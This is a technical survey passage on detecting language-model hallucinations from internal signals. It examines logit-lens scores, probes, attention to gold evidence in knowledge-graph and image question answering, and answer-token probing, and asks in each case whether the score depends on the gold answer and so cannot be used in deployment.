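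Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* why a model gets some facts wrong that it can also get right. They wrote over 30,000 prompts, with several wordings for each fact, and looked for facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right under one wording and wrong under another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information.

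They traced three tokens through the layers and recorded how often each ranked first or in the top five. The table gives the highest frequency reached before the output layer, averaged over types of fact.

| Curve | Wording of the prompt | Token traced | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful recall | answered correctly | gold, which is also the emitted token | 77.6% | 93.2% |
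| Failed recall | answered incorrectly | gold | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Hallucinated recall | answered incorrectly | emitted | 68.0% | 92.7% |

Only the failed-recall curve requires looking up a token that the model did not produce. It supports the study's main finding that in most failures, the correct answer never ranked first at any layer. In some failures it did, but later layers suppressed it.

Yu, Cao and colleagues used the correct answer to sort models' errors by cause in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024). In their account, MLPs in the lower layers first retrieve many attributes of the subject (enrichment), and attention in the upper layers then selects the one asked for (extraction). They ran about 80,000 fill-in queries on six- to seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. For each wrong answer, they applied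 the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token and found the correct answer's best rank across all layers. If that rank was outside the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens for Llama-2), they called the error an enrichment failure. Otherwise, they called it an extraction failure.

By this rule, 78% of Llama-2's errors and 70% of Pythia's were extraction failures, against 33% of GPT-J's. These shares depend on the choice of a 1% cutoff. Patching gave some independent support. They measured log[p(o′)/p(o)], where o′ is the model's wrong answer and o the true one, and found that the lower MLPs contributed most to the enrichment failures and the upper attention modules to the extraction failures. The experiment uses the true answer both in this ratio and in selecting random disturbances of the input, because they kept only those that made the model prefer o.

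A running system cannot sort its errors this way, so it matters whether the two kinds differ in something it can measure. Yu and colleagues compared the entropy of the model's output, which requires neither o nor o′. They write that the model is less certain in enrichment failures, but in their table those failures have slightly lower entropy (4.54 against 4.76), which indicates more certainty.

They propose fine-tuning the model so that its MLPs retrieve more of the true answer and its attention modules favor it over the wrong one. They do not propose a detector. The fine-tuning uses gold answers only in training. It raised Llama-2's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, to 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the test questions were paraphrases of the training questions, so the result does not show an improvement on questions whose answers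 were not supplied in training.

The most recent of the three, by Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, separates whether the correct token can be read inside the model from whether the model selects it. They used 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts about entities, and eight models with one to eight billion parameters, and later added five Qwen3 models. Their reading score is the highest log-probability that the gold token a reaches in the middle layers:

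Read = max log p_ℓ(a), over layers from 40% to 90% of the model's depth

They call a wrong answer readable if the gold token's score is higher than that of every decoy, where the decoys are up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. Selection depends on a margin at the output,

M(a) = logit(a) − logit(b)

where b is the strongest other token. (They count only tokens that contain a letter or a digit.) Both formulas need the gold token, and the decoys need it too, since they must exclude it.

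Across the eight models, the logit lens recovered the correct answer in 23% to 42% of failures, and a trained probe recovered it in 27% to 31%. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight decoys. The logit lens, the trained probe and a tuned lens often succeeded on different failures, and all three recovered the answer in only 10% to 16%.

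Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final state to give the gold token the support that is typical of the model's correct answers. With u as the gold token's direction in the residual stream, π as the state's current projection on it and T as the median projection among successes, the edit is

h → h + (T − π)u

The edit made the model select the correct first token in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random edit of the same size. But the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of failures, because the model often continued with the wrong name. Readable failures were no easier to repair than unreadable ones.

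Ruscio and Thompson do not claim to have built a detector, and they state that the edit is not an "answer-blind" correction method because it points at the gold token. These figures come from a revised version. The original code normalized the final state twice, and they withdrew their division of models into two types, which depended on that error.

### Replacing the correct token with the emitted one

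Replacing y* in the formula with the model's own answer ŷ is an obvious way to make these scores deployable, but it changes what the margin M measures. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, M(y*) is positive when the first token is right and negative when it is wrong, so it would detect first-token errors with an AUROC of 1.0 by construction. This is more direct than the leakage in Jethani and colleagues' lemmas, because the sign of the score is itself the correctness label. M(ŷ) is never negative. It measures how far the chosen token is ahead of the runner-up, and its sign doesn't indicate whether the choice was right.

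Averaging over layers doesn't solve the problem. Here are invented logit-lens probabilities for three questions. The model wrongly answers that the capital of Turkey is Istanbul and answers the other two correctly.

| Question | Token traced | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Turkey | Ankara (gold) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Capital of Turkey | Istanbul (emitted) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
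| Capital of Canada | Ottawa (both) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | Astana (both) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

With the gold token, the wrong answer, Istanbul, has a mean score of 0.18, and a cutoff of 0.20 separates it from the correct answers, Ottawa (0.36) and Astana (0.25). If the emitted token is used instead, Istanbul's score rises to 0.36, so any cutoff that flagged it would also flag both correct answers. The score now measures how strongly the model favors the answer it gave, and a confident wrong answer can score as high as a confident correct one.

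A running system can detect that the leading answer changed between layers, for example from Ankara at layer 16 to Istanbul in the final output. But the change alone doesn't show whether the later layers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one or corrected a wrong guess, as when Toronto leads early and Ottawa is the final answer.

The data from Jiang and colleagues show the same loss. How often the gold token ranks first differs by 46 percentage points between successful and failed prompts, and how often it ranks in the top five differs by 37 points. If the emitted token is used for both groups of prompts, the differences shrink to 10 points and half a point.

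Models also make confident errors on questions they are able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports hallucinations in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty despite knowing the right one, and finds that existing mitigation methods do little against them. *HACK* (2025) looks for such cases by checking that a model consistently answers a question correctly when asked directly, then rewording the prompt until it errs.

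The emitted token's trace may still be useful, because its shape can differ between correct and wrong answers even when its height does not. In Jiang and colleagues' averages, correct answers tended to emerge around layer 20 of 32, while wrong ones were often visible in the tuned lens from the early layers. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine to classify outputs by the emitted token's probability at each layer. With the logit-lens and tuned-lens curves together, it distinguished correct from hallucinated outputs with 82% to 88% accuracy on four models. They present it as a detector and correctly point out that it doesn't need the correct answer to run, since gold answers are used only to label its training cases.

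The accuracy may still be inflated. The researchers shuffled all the curves and held out 20%, so different wordings of the same question could fall on both sides of the split. Also, only about half of the errors in a sample they sorted by hand named a wrong entity. The others were irrelevant or, like the reply about Isaac Barrow, expressed uncertainty. An answer that begins with "not" may be easier to recognize as an error than one that begins with the wrong city. A fairer test would hold out whole facts, or whole types of fact, and include only errors that name an entity of the right kind.

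### Multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice question, the correct answer is among the options given to a running system, but it isn't marked. The system can therefore trace every option and compare them. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the tokens of four answer options at each layer and groups them by their rank at the output, neither of which requires the answer key. Its layer-wise accuracy does require the key, because it is the share of questions on which the correct option ranks first at a given layer.

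Sun (2025), in *CHAIR*, turns such traces into a method for choosing an answer. For a candidate a with tokens a₁ to a_T, the score at layer ℓ is

s_ℓ(a) = Σ log p_ℓ(a_j | x, a₁ … a_{j−1}), summed over j = 1 to T

A program summarizes each candidate's trace in six numbers, including its mean, its slope and the final score, and a logistic regression uses them to estimate the probability that the candidate is true. Training requires labeled questions, but at test time the program treats all candidates alike. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of questions on which a true answer scored highest rose from 41% to 51% for Llama-3-8B and from 48% to 53% for Mistral-7B. About 15 labeled questions were enough for a stable gain. A logistic regression trained on MMLU, a set of exam questions, improved Llama's TruthfulQA result by nearly as much, which suggests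 that it had learned more than patterns specific to one benchmark.

*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) uses no labels, even for fitting. It chooses among three corrections based on how the candidate answers' scores change across layers. One correction, used only when the final layer's prediction is uncertain, switches to the layer where the leading candidate is furthest ahead relative to the overall uncertainty. With the same settings throughout, TRACE improved results for all 15 models on all three benchmarks, and the share of questions on which a true answer scored highest rose by an average of 12 percentage points.

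Ranade's examples show why a fixed rule such as "trust the middle layers" would not work. Asked whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila, one model favored the answer that the benchmark counts as true through most of its layers but not at the end. Asked where Vestfold was born, a model favored the true answer only in the earliest layers. On a question about cat food, the true answer moved ahead midway through the layers, but several false ones stayed close. The algorithm runs without the answer key, though a person needs it to describe the traces this way.

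These methods can be used in deployment when the user supplies the options, as in an exam. For an open question, a program would have to generate the candidate answers, and the correct one may be missing, as sometimes happened in Gekhman and colleagues' study.

Choosing the best option is also easier than detecting errors, because the scores only have to be comparable within one question. A detector with a single cutoff needs scores that are comparable across questions. Sun's traces sum log-probabilities over tokens, so in the lower layers a candidate's score depends mainly on its length. The benchmark results do not show whether a cutoff on the classifier's output would separate true from false answers to different questions.

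## Attention to evidence that someone has already marked

The methods covered so far use the gold answer as the class or token to explain. A score can also depend on the gold answer through the gold evidence E*, even if y* does not appear in its formula. For example, a score may measure how much of a model's attention goes to the passage that supports the correct answer.

One such case is Graph Grounding and Alignment (GGA), a hallucination detector from December 2025 for RAG systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph. The graph stores facts as triples that link two entities by a relation, such as (Titanic, genre, romance). The system adds the retrieved triples to the prompt as text.

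### Path reliance and semantic alignment

GGA uses two scores based on the model's internals. The Path Reliance Degree (PRD) measures how much the model's attention concentrates on the triples along the shortest path from the question entity to the answer entity. GGA treats a high PRD as a warning sign, on the theory that the model is taking a shortcut. The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures how similar the model's representations of its answer are to the retrieved triples, and here a low score is the warning sign.

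Let a(t, g) be the attention that a token t of the answer gives to triple g, G the set of triples in the prompt, and P the set of those on the shortest paths. In simplified form, which leaves out how the scores combine layers and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module),

PRD = Σ a(t, g) over g in P ÷ Σ a(t, g) over g in G, averaged over t

SAS = sim(f(t), e(g)), averaged over t and over g in G

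Here f(t) is the feed-forward network's representation of token t, e(g) is a representation of triple g, and sim is a vector similarity measure, such as the cosine. If 0.3 of an answer token's attention goes to the path and 0.1 to the other triples, its PRD is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75.

Neither formula mentions the correct answer, but both P and G depend on it.

### How the gold answer selects the triples

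GGA's preprocessing begins with the entities in the question and the "answer entities". It finds all the shortest paths between them, up to three steps long, and puts every triple on these paths into G. It then collects the other triples that touch an entity on a path and ranks them by

score = 3 × (touches a path) + 2 × (touches a question entity) + 2 × (touches an answer entity)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The highest-ranked triples fill the remaining places until G has 20.

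The "answer entities" must be the gold ones. The program can't take them from the model's own answer when it builds G, because the model reads G before it writes that answer.

For the question "What genre is the movie Titanic?", the shortest path is the triple that gives the genre as romance, so the prompt is certain to contain the correct answer. The filler also depends on that answer, since a triple that places *The Notebook* in the romance genre gets two points for containing it, while one about James Cameron's nationality gets none.

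The gold answer therefore determines both what PRD counts as the path and what goes into the model's prompt. A real retriever has to rank triples from the question alone and will sometimes miss one that is needed to answer it. GGA's test data contain no such misses, because the preprocessing guarantees that the path is in the prompt. The model made all its errors with the answer in the prompt, so the results do not show how well GGA would detect errors caused by bad retrieval.

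Running GGA's published procedure on a new question requires supplying the answer first. The GGA paper describes the method as a plug-and-play detector that requires no fine-tuning, which is true of the language model, since the method leaves it unchanged.

### Where GGA's accuracy comes from

The developers tested GGA on MetaQA-1hop, a set of film questions whose answers are one step away from the question's entity in the graph. An answer counted as a hallucination if it did not match a gold answer after normalization. They trained a classifier on PRD, SAS and six features of the output text, and also on smaller sets of features. The AUROCs were:

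| Features | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| SAS | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| PRD, SAS and six text features | 0.833 | 0.851 |

PRD depends most directly on the gold answer, but its error detection is close to chance. The sum of first-token probabilities that Yeom and colleagues computed also needs the gold answer and detected errors far better, so the gold answer does not help a detector much if the score uses it badly.

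The text features are the output's length, its repetitiveness, its average word length, its share of unique words, whether it starts with "ans:", and its number of commas and question marks. None of these requires the gold answer. Adding them produces slightly more than half of the full detector's margin over guessing for both models (0.175 of 0.333 for Llama-2 and 0.178 of 0.351 for Qwen2.5). The text features' true share may be larger, since they may also detect many of the errors that PRD and SAS detect. A classifier trained on the text features alone would settle this, but the table of feature sets does not include one.

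The main comparison with other detectors is misleading because it labels GGA "PRD + SAS" but lists AUROCs of 0.834 and 0.853, which are close to the results with all eight features. PRD and SAS alone would still have ranked first on Qwen2.5, but on Llama-2 their AUROC of 0.657 is below the 0.691 of a detector based on text embeddings.

That detector is one of three whose published descriptions contradict each other about what the detector compares the output with. All three measure similarity, divergence or logical contradiction between the output and another text. The main description says this text is the gold answer, which would make all three answer-dependent, but the implementation details say it is the question. The results suggest that the implementation details are right. The three detectors' AUROCs range from 0.487 to 0.691, and a comparison with the gold answer should score far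 higher because matching the gold answer also decides the label. If so, GGA, which used the gold answer, was compared with detectors that did not.

The developers' analysis of 5,000 responses also casts doubt on their interpretation of PRD. They split the responses at the median of each score and found these hallucination rates:

| | Low PRD | High PRD |
|---|---|---|
| High SAS | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Low SAS | 22.2% | 10.9% |

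High PRD goes with more hallucinations when SAS is high, but with fewer when SAS is low. The developers suggest that scattered attention is especially harmful when the answer is poorly aligned with the graph. The low-SAS result also has a simpler explanation. In a one-step question, the path is the triple that states the correct answer, so a high PRD means that the model attended to the right fact, which hardly seems like over-reliance.

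### Paths to the generated answer

An obvious fix is to find the shortest path to the answer the model gave. Suppose the question is "Who directed Titanic?" and the prompt contains four triples. The table shows invented shares of attention for a correct and a wrong answer.

| | Model answers "James Cameron" | Model answers "Kate Winslet" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to (Titanic, director, James Cameron) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
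| Attention to (Titanic, actor, Kate Winslet) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Attention to (Titanic, genre, romance) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention to (Titanic, year, 1997) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| PRD with the path to the gold answer | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| PRD with the path to the generated answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the gold path, PRD is 0.70 for the correct answer and 0.10 for the wrong one. With the generated path, it is 0.70 for both, because it then measures whether the model attended to a triple that contains its own answer, and a model that copies the wrong name from the graph also does that. The same thing happened to the logit-lens scores when the emitted token replaced the gold token.

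The path itself may still be informative. The path to Kate Winslet runs through the relation "actor", although the question asks for the director, and a program could check for such mismatches. If the model had answered "Steven Spielberg", there would be no path within these four triples. PRD would then be undefined, but the missing path would be a useful warning that the supplied facts don't contain that answer.

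Changing the path does not fix the prompt, because the program selects the triples before the model generates an answer. The program could let the model answer from a larger graph first and then prune the graph around that answer, but this would favor triples near the first answer even if it was wrong. A deployable version has to use whatever triples an ordinary retriever returns. It could compute SAS over all of them without marking a path, and could also compute scores that separate the model's use of its context from its use of stored knowledge. It is unknown whether SAS would keep its AUROC of 0.63 on such graphs, because the published figure comes from graphs pruned with the gold answer.

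### Attention inside a gold box

For questions about images, the gold evidence is usually a bounding box, a rectangle around the region that shows the answer. Multimodal language models divide an image into patches and turn these into image tokens, which they process along with the words. A researcher with a gold box can measure how much the model attends to the tokens for the patches inside it.

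Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, did this for TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The dataset does not mark which piece of text holds the answer, so they drew the boxes by hand and kept the 4,370 questions with a single relevant region. Some patches attract attention whatever the question is, and the researchers corrected for this by dividing the attention to each patch i by its attention under a generic instruction:

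A_rel(i) = A(i | question) / A(i | "Write a general description of the image.")

They call this relative attention, and it doesn't require a box. The box enters in the next step, the attention ratio:

ratio = Σ A_rel(i) over i in the gold box ÷ the average of the same sum over all boxes of that size

A ratio above 1 means the gold box received more relative attention than a typical box of its size. The average ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models tested, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models usually locate the right region but fail to make out small details in it.

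Given these results, the attention ratio would be a poor error detector even for someone who had the gold boxes. Later studies found a closer link between attention and correctness. In *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the mean attention inside the gold box by the mean attention over the whole image. For example, if an image has 576 tokens and a 12-token box receives 10% of the attention, the ratio is (0.10/12) / (1/576), or 4.8. Across seven models and 1,450 TextVQA questions, correct answers had higher ratios than wrong ones. Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered both the ratio and the accuracy.

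In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar link on a benchmark of misleading images. They turned the gold boxes into a target distribution over the image tokens and measured the KL divergence between the model's attention and this target. The model hallucinated more often when the divergence was larger.

Differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Peng and colleagues did not correct for patches that attract attention under any instruction, and they measured attention from the last token of the question. Zhang and colleagues measured it from the position where the answer begins, and Hu and colleagues measured it from the response tokens, in a newer model they had trained with reinforcement learning. The choice of layer may also matter. *ConFoThinking* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a model gave a wrong answer after choosing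 a region that barely overlapped the gold box. The middle layers still attended more to the gold box, while the late layers attended more to the chosen region, so two studies could reach different conclusions about the same wrong answer by reading different layers.

All four studies use the gold boxes offline in these analyses, and none proposes running the measurement on a new image, where no one has drawn the box. Replacing the gold box with the region of the same size that receives the most attention would not help. Zhang and colleagues' ratio would then always be at least 1, because the highest value cannot be below the average. It would measure how concentrated the model's attention was, but not whether it was on the right part of the image.

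### Signals that need no box

The simplest score that doesn't need a box is total attention to the image, which assumes that a model hallucinates when it ignores the image. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, a model wrongly answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.58. Its attention to the image stayed high as the wrong answer gained probability, and peaked in the layer where that answer was most probable.

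Cao and colleagues instead measure how sharply attention varies between neighboring patches. They arrange each head's attention on the image grid, apply a Laplace filter, which responds to differences between a patch and its neighbors, and average the size of the response over heads:

E_ℓ = average over heads of ‖Laplace filter applied to the attention map at layer ℓ‖

In the cricket example, the layer with the highest E was one where "Yes" had begun to rise, and the layer with the lowest E was the only one that preferred "No". On a set of questions the model had answered wrongly, the layer with the lowest E gave the correct answer 43% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the layer with the most attention to the image.

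The 43% is less impressive than it looks, because when a model has answered a yes-or-no question wrongly, any layer that prefers the opposite answer is right. To judge the signal as a detector, we would also need to know how often the lowest-energy layer disagrees with a correct answer. Cao and colleagues use E to adjust the model's output by subtracting some of the highest-energy layer's logits from the final ones. Both E and the adjustment can be computed for a new image without the correct answer, since the layers are chosen by their energy.

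### Cropping without a box

Zhang and colleagues tested their account of the errors by giving the models a second, enlarged image cropped around the gold box. They divided the questions by the size of the box relative to the image:

| Model | Small box: original image | Small box: with gold crop | Large box: original image | Large box: with gold crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% | 55.8% | 36.3% | 45.7% |
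| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

The crop helped most when the box was small, as expected if the models had trouble with fine detail. But it also removed most of the distracting text and, for these questions, showed the models where the answer was, so some of the gain may have come from help with locating the region.

This experiment uses gold evidence in the model's input, so a running system could not repeat it. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed three ways of choosing the crop from the model's internals:

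- **Relative attention** uses A_rel as a map of importance. It requires a second run of the model with the generic instruction.
- **Gradient-weighted attention** multiplies each attention weight by the sensitivity of the output to that weight, and ignores negative sensitivities.
- **Image gradient** measures the sensitivity of the output to each pixel, ignores areas without edges, and averages the rest over patches.

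Like Grad-CAM, the two gradient methods need a target. Zhang and colleagues use the log-probability of the token to which the model assigns the highest probability at the start of its answer. The target is therefore ŷ rather than y*, so the methods are deployable.

To turn a map into a crop, a program slides windows of several sizes over the image and finds where each size covers the most importance. It then picks the size whose best position stands out most from the positions next to it. This avoids windows so small or so large that moving them slightly makes no difference. The model receives both the crop and the original image, so it still has the wider view.

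The table shows accuracy on TextVQA and on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in very large images.

| Source of the crop | LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5, V* | InstructBLIP, TextVQA | InstructBLIP, V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.8% | 42.4% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Relative attention | 55.2% | 62.3% | 45.4% | 42.4% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.1% | 57.1% | 45.7% | 37.7% |
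| Image gradient | 51.7% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 37.2% |

The gains on TextVQA are large for both models. On V*, InstructBLIP's gains from the two gradient methods are only three or four questions. LLaVA's 20-point gain with relative attention depended largely on dividing the huge images into blocks before computing the map. Without this step, its accuracy was 47.6%.

Cropping to the gold box raised LLaVA's accuracy on the 4,370 questions from about 47% to 64%, weighting the size groups by their numbers of questions. The best crop that didn't use a gold box raised it from 48% to 56% on the full set of 5,000 questions. The sets differ slightly, but the method without a gold box, which is the deployable one, seems to achieve about half of the gain.

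LLaVA took between 0.9 and 2.4 seconds to produce the crops on a graphics processor. Crops chosen with separate vision models raised its accuracy on TextVQA less, to 49.4% at most. On general benchmarks with mostly large objects, the two attention methods raised LLaVA's accuracy by less than two points. Zhang and colleagues note that cropping helps least with counting and with relations between objects, because the model may need to see several regions.

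These methods improve answers but do not score them. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a crop around the wrong region from a correct one.

Peng and colleagues also moved from a diagnostic that uses gold boxes to a method that runs without them. The method is meant to find the attention heads that attend to the relevant part of the image. For each head, they compute R, its average attention to an image token relative to its average over all tokens, and H, the entropy of its attention over the image, which is high when attention is spread out. They keep the half of the heads in each layer with the highest R, then choose those with the lowest H/R. They used the gold boxes to check that these heads attend to the relevant regions.

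Blocking the chosen heads' attention to the image cut the TextVQA accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 87.6% to 24.3%, while blocking the same number of random heads cut it only to 83.4%. The selection therefore finds heads that matter for accuracy without using a box. Peng and colleagues average these heads' attention maps, subtract a map produced by heads that attend to uninformative background, and strengthen attention to the patches that remain above a threshold.

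Strengthening attention in this way improved accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the gains were two points or less, though Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 66.7% to 74.0% on HaloQuest, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations. *Keep Images in Sight* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on the same model with questions about whether an object was in the picture. It made almost no difference, so finding the right heads evidently doesn't always lead to better answers. Accuracy was 85.2% with the method and 85.8% without it. When a long text separated the image from the question, accuracy was 52.0% with the method and 51.6% without it.

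### Boxes for training and for diagnosis

Gold boxes can also help to train a model that will later run without them. Hu and colleagues use them in reinforcement learning, where a model normally earns a reward only for a correct final answer. Such a reward can't distinguish an answer based on the image from a lucky guess. They therefore add a penalty for attention that strays from the gold boxes:

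penalty = D_KL(model's attention over the image ‖ target distribution)

The target puts most of its weight inside the boxes and spreads a tenth evenly over the image. The penalty applies only to responses with correct answers, because attention in wrong ones may be a bad guide. Training therefore uses the gold answer twice, to judge the responses and to produce the boxes, since the annotation program starts from the question and its answer. After training, the model receives only the image and the question. Depending on the model, the average score over 11 benchmarks was 2.5 to 3.1 points higher than with the same reinforcement learning without boxes.

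Wu and colleagues use gold boxes to train a model to concentrate its attention on the relevant region in one layer, because no single layer was reliable in the original model. The layer with the strongest attention to the gold box varied between images, and the most common one came first in only 19.3% of cases. The trained model writes a short phrase describing what to look for, and a second network converts the attention from that phrase into a crop. As with a probe, the method uses gold evidence only during training.

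Other work uses the boxes only to measure a method's effect. Xu and colleagues studied models that lose track of an image when a long text separates it from the question. Their remedy changes the position codes stored with the image tokens, as if the image came directly before the question. Applying it requires neither boxes nor answers, and it improved 97 of 100 combinations of model and task. Xu and colleagues did need the reference answers to check whether the models were attending to the right part of the image, because they measured the share of image attention that went to text containing the answer. With the remedy, that share rose modestly, by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points in the six models they examined, but it rose in 88% to 95% of the images, depending on the model.

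Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, needed both a box and the correct answer, because they were asking why models make errors. If a model says that a red traffic light is green, either its representation of the image lacks the information that the light is red, or the information is there and the model fails to use it. To distinguish these cases, they apply the logit lens to the image tokens inside the object's box. At layer ℓ and image token k, the score is

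s_ℓ(k) = share of competing tokens that rank below the correct attribute

Suppose the correct color, red, ranks 40th in the vocabulary at one image token, while yellow ranks 12th, green 90th and blue 300th. Two of the three competitors rank below red, so the score is 2/3. A logistic regression combines the scores from all layers to predict whether the attribute is present. A second probe similarly tests whether the object itself is represented.

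By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. A probe can report evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues also estimated how often it did so after they made the object harder to see. Correcting for this gave lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which rely on an assumption about how the probe behaves on altered images.

The probes' AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.91 measure how well they recognize objects and attributes that annotators marked as present, not how well they detect wrong answers. However, the attribute probe can score any candidate, so a running system could give it the model's own answer and a box from an object detector. The probe would then test whether the image tokens support "green", without needing to know that the light is red.

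## Choosing where to read the model, and how to tune the score, with the answer in hand

A probe can score a new output without the gold answer, but researchers first have to choose which of the model's internals it reads. A model with 32 layers that writes a 50-token answer produces 1,600 vectors, one for each layer and token, and a typical probe reads just one of them. Other scores have weights and cutoffs to set. Researchers often use gold answers to make these choices. Some procedures need the gold answer again for every new output, while others use it only once, to fix a setting, which can still make the reported AUROC too high.

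### Reading the answer's own tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked which token a probe should read. They gave questions from ten datasets to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, let the models answer at any length, and left out refusals. They counted every error as a hallucination, including arithmetic mistakes and biased readings of a sentence. For each token position, they trained a logistic regression on the model's internal vector to predict whether the answer was correct.

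Suppose the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response or the last token of the question. Orgad and colleagues read "Hartford". They define the exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, whatever the model writes afterward. These are some of their AUROCs for the instruction-tuned models:

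| Token the probe reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

TriviaQA consists of trivia questions and Math of word problems, while in Winobias the model must identify which of two professions a pronoun refers to. Reading the model at the exact answer instead of the last token of the response adds 18 points for Mistral on Math but only two for Llama on TriviaQA.

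Some other results show no gain. For the base Mistral model, probing the exact answer scored 0.78 on questions about film roles, against 0.79 for the last token. On a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 0.84, against 0.88 for the end of the question. On TriviaQA, the same model's lowest token probability within the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.84 for the probe, so an untrained score did as well once someone had located the answer.

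Maps of AUROC across all layers and tokens show a fairly consistent pattern. The signal is strong right after the question, weakens as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer and partly recovers at the end. Orgad and colleagues suggest the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. It can't reflect the particular answer, because the model hasn't written one yet.

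### Finding the answer tokens

A running system has the response, but nothing in it marks "Hartford" as the answer. Exact answer tokens are defined as the tokens that affect correctness, so finding them by that definition requires knowing what is correct. Orgad and colleagues instead used simple rules when a question had a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, such as those in TriviaQA, a program marked the gold answer if it appeared in the response. If it didn't, they gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the question and the response and had it copy out the short answer, with up to five attempts. They dropped the questions for which this produced no valid answer.

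The same search largely decides the label, because Orgad and colleagues generally count a response as correct if it contains the gold answer before any wrong alternative. So on open questions, the search for the gold answer located nearly all the correct answers, and a language model located nearly all the wrong ones. Any systematic difference between the two methods can therefore help predict the label.

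For example, suppose one model answers "Canberra, Australia" and another answers "Sydney, Australia". The search marks "Canberra" in the first answer, because that is the gold answer. The language model might copy out "Sydney, Australia" from the second, so that the last marked token is "Australia". If this happens often, a probe can do well by recognizing names of countries.

Suppose the language model includes an extra word in 20% of wrong answers, the search never does, and a probe can always recognize the extra word. In 20% of the pairs of a bad and a good answer, the probe then ranks the bad one higher just because of that word. If its AUROC would otherwise be 0.75, it rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80. Nobody has reported how often such extra words occur, so this is only an illustration, but a modest difference in extraction could produce a gain of the size found on some datasets.

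Dropping questions may also affect the result. The search can't fail on a response that contains the gold answer, so nearly all the dropped responses must be wrong. Orgad and colleagues sensibly dropped them so that a failed extraction wouldn't become a sign of an incorrect answer. But a deployed system will encounter such responses and needs a rule for them, such as having a person review every response without an identifiable answer.

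Orgad and colleagues say that a language model could have extracted every answer, correct or not, and that they used the gold answer to make the experiments more efficient. As a check, they had each of the four models extract the answers from its own responses to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with success rates of 95% to 99%. A running system can therefore find the answer tokens without the gold answer or a second model, but this check doesn't establish whether the probe keeps its AUROC when it reads tokens found this way.

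The Winobias results are somewhat reassuring because the answers come from a fixed set, the two professions in the sentence, so a rule can look for either one without knowing which is correct. If the rules worked this way, the gains of 10 and 7 points on Winobias don't come from the use of two extraction methods. Orgad and colleagues also found that the token just after the exact answer worked about as well as the answer's last token, so a small error in position matters little. However, the next token also depends on where the marked text ends, and could carry the same clue.

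Later work used one extraction method for all answers. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o extract the short answer from each response without seeing the gold answer. They prompted it to extract the answer whether or not it was correct, and included the example of a response that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. In a manual check, 96.62% of the extractions were accurate. Luo and colleagues also dropped responses if extraction still failed after five attempts, but here extraction could also fail for correct responses.

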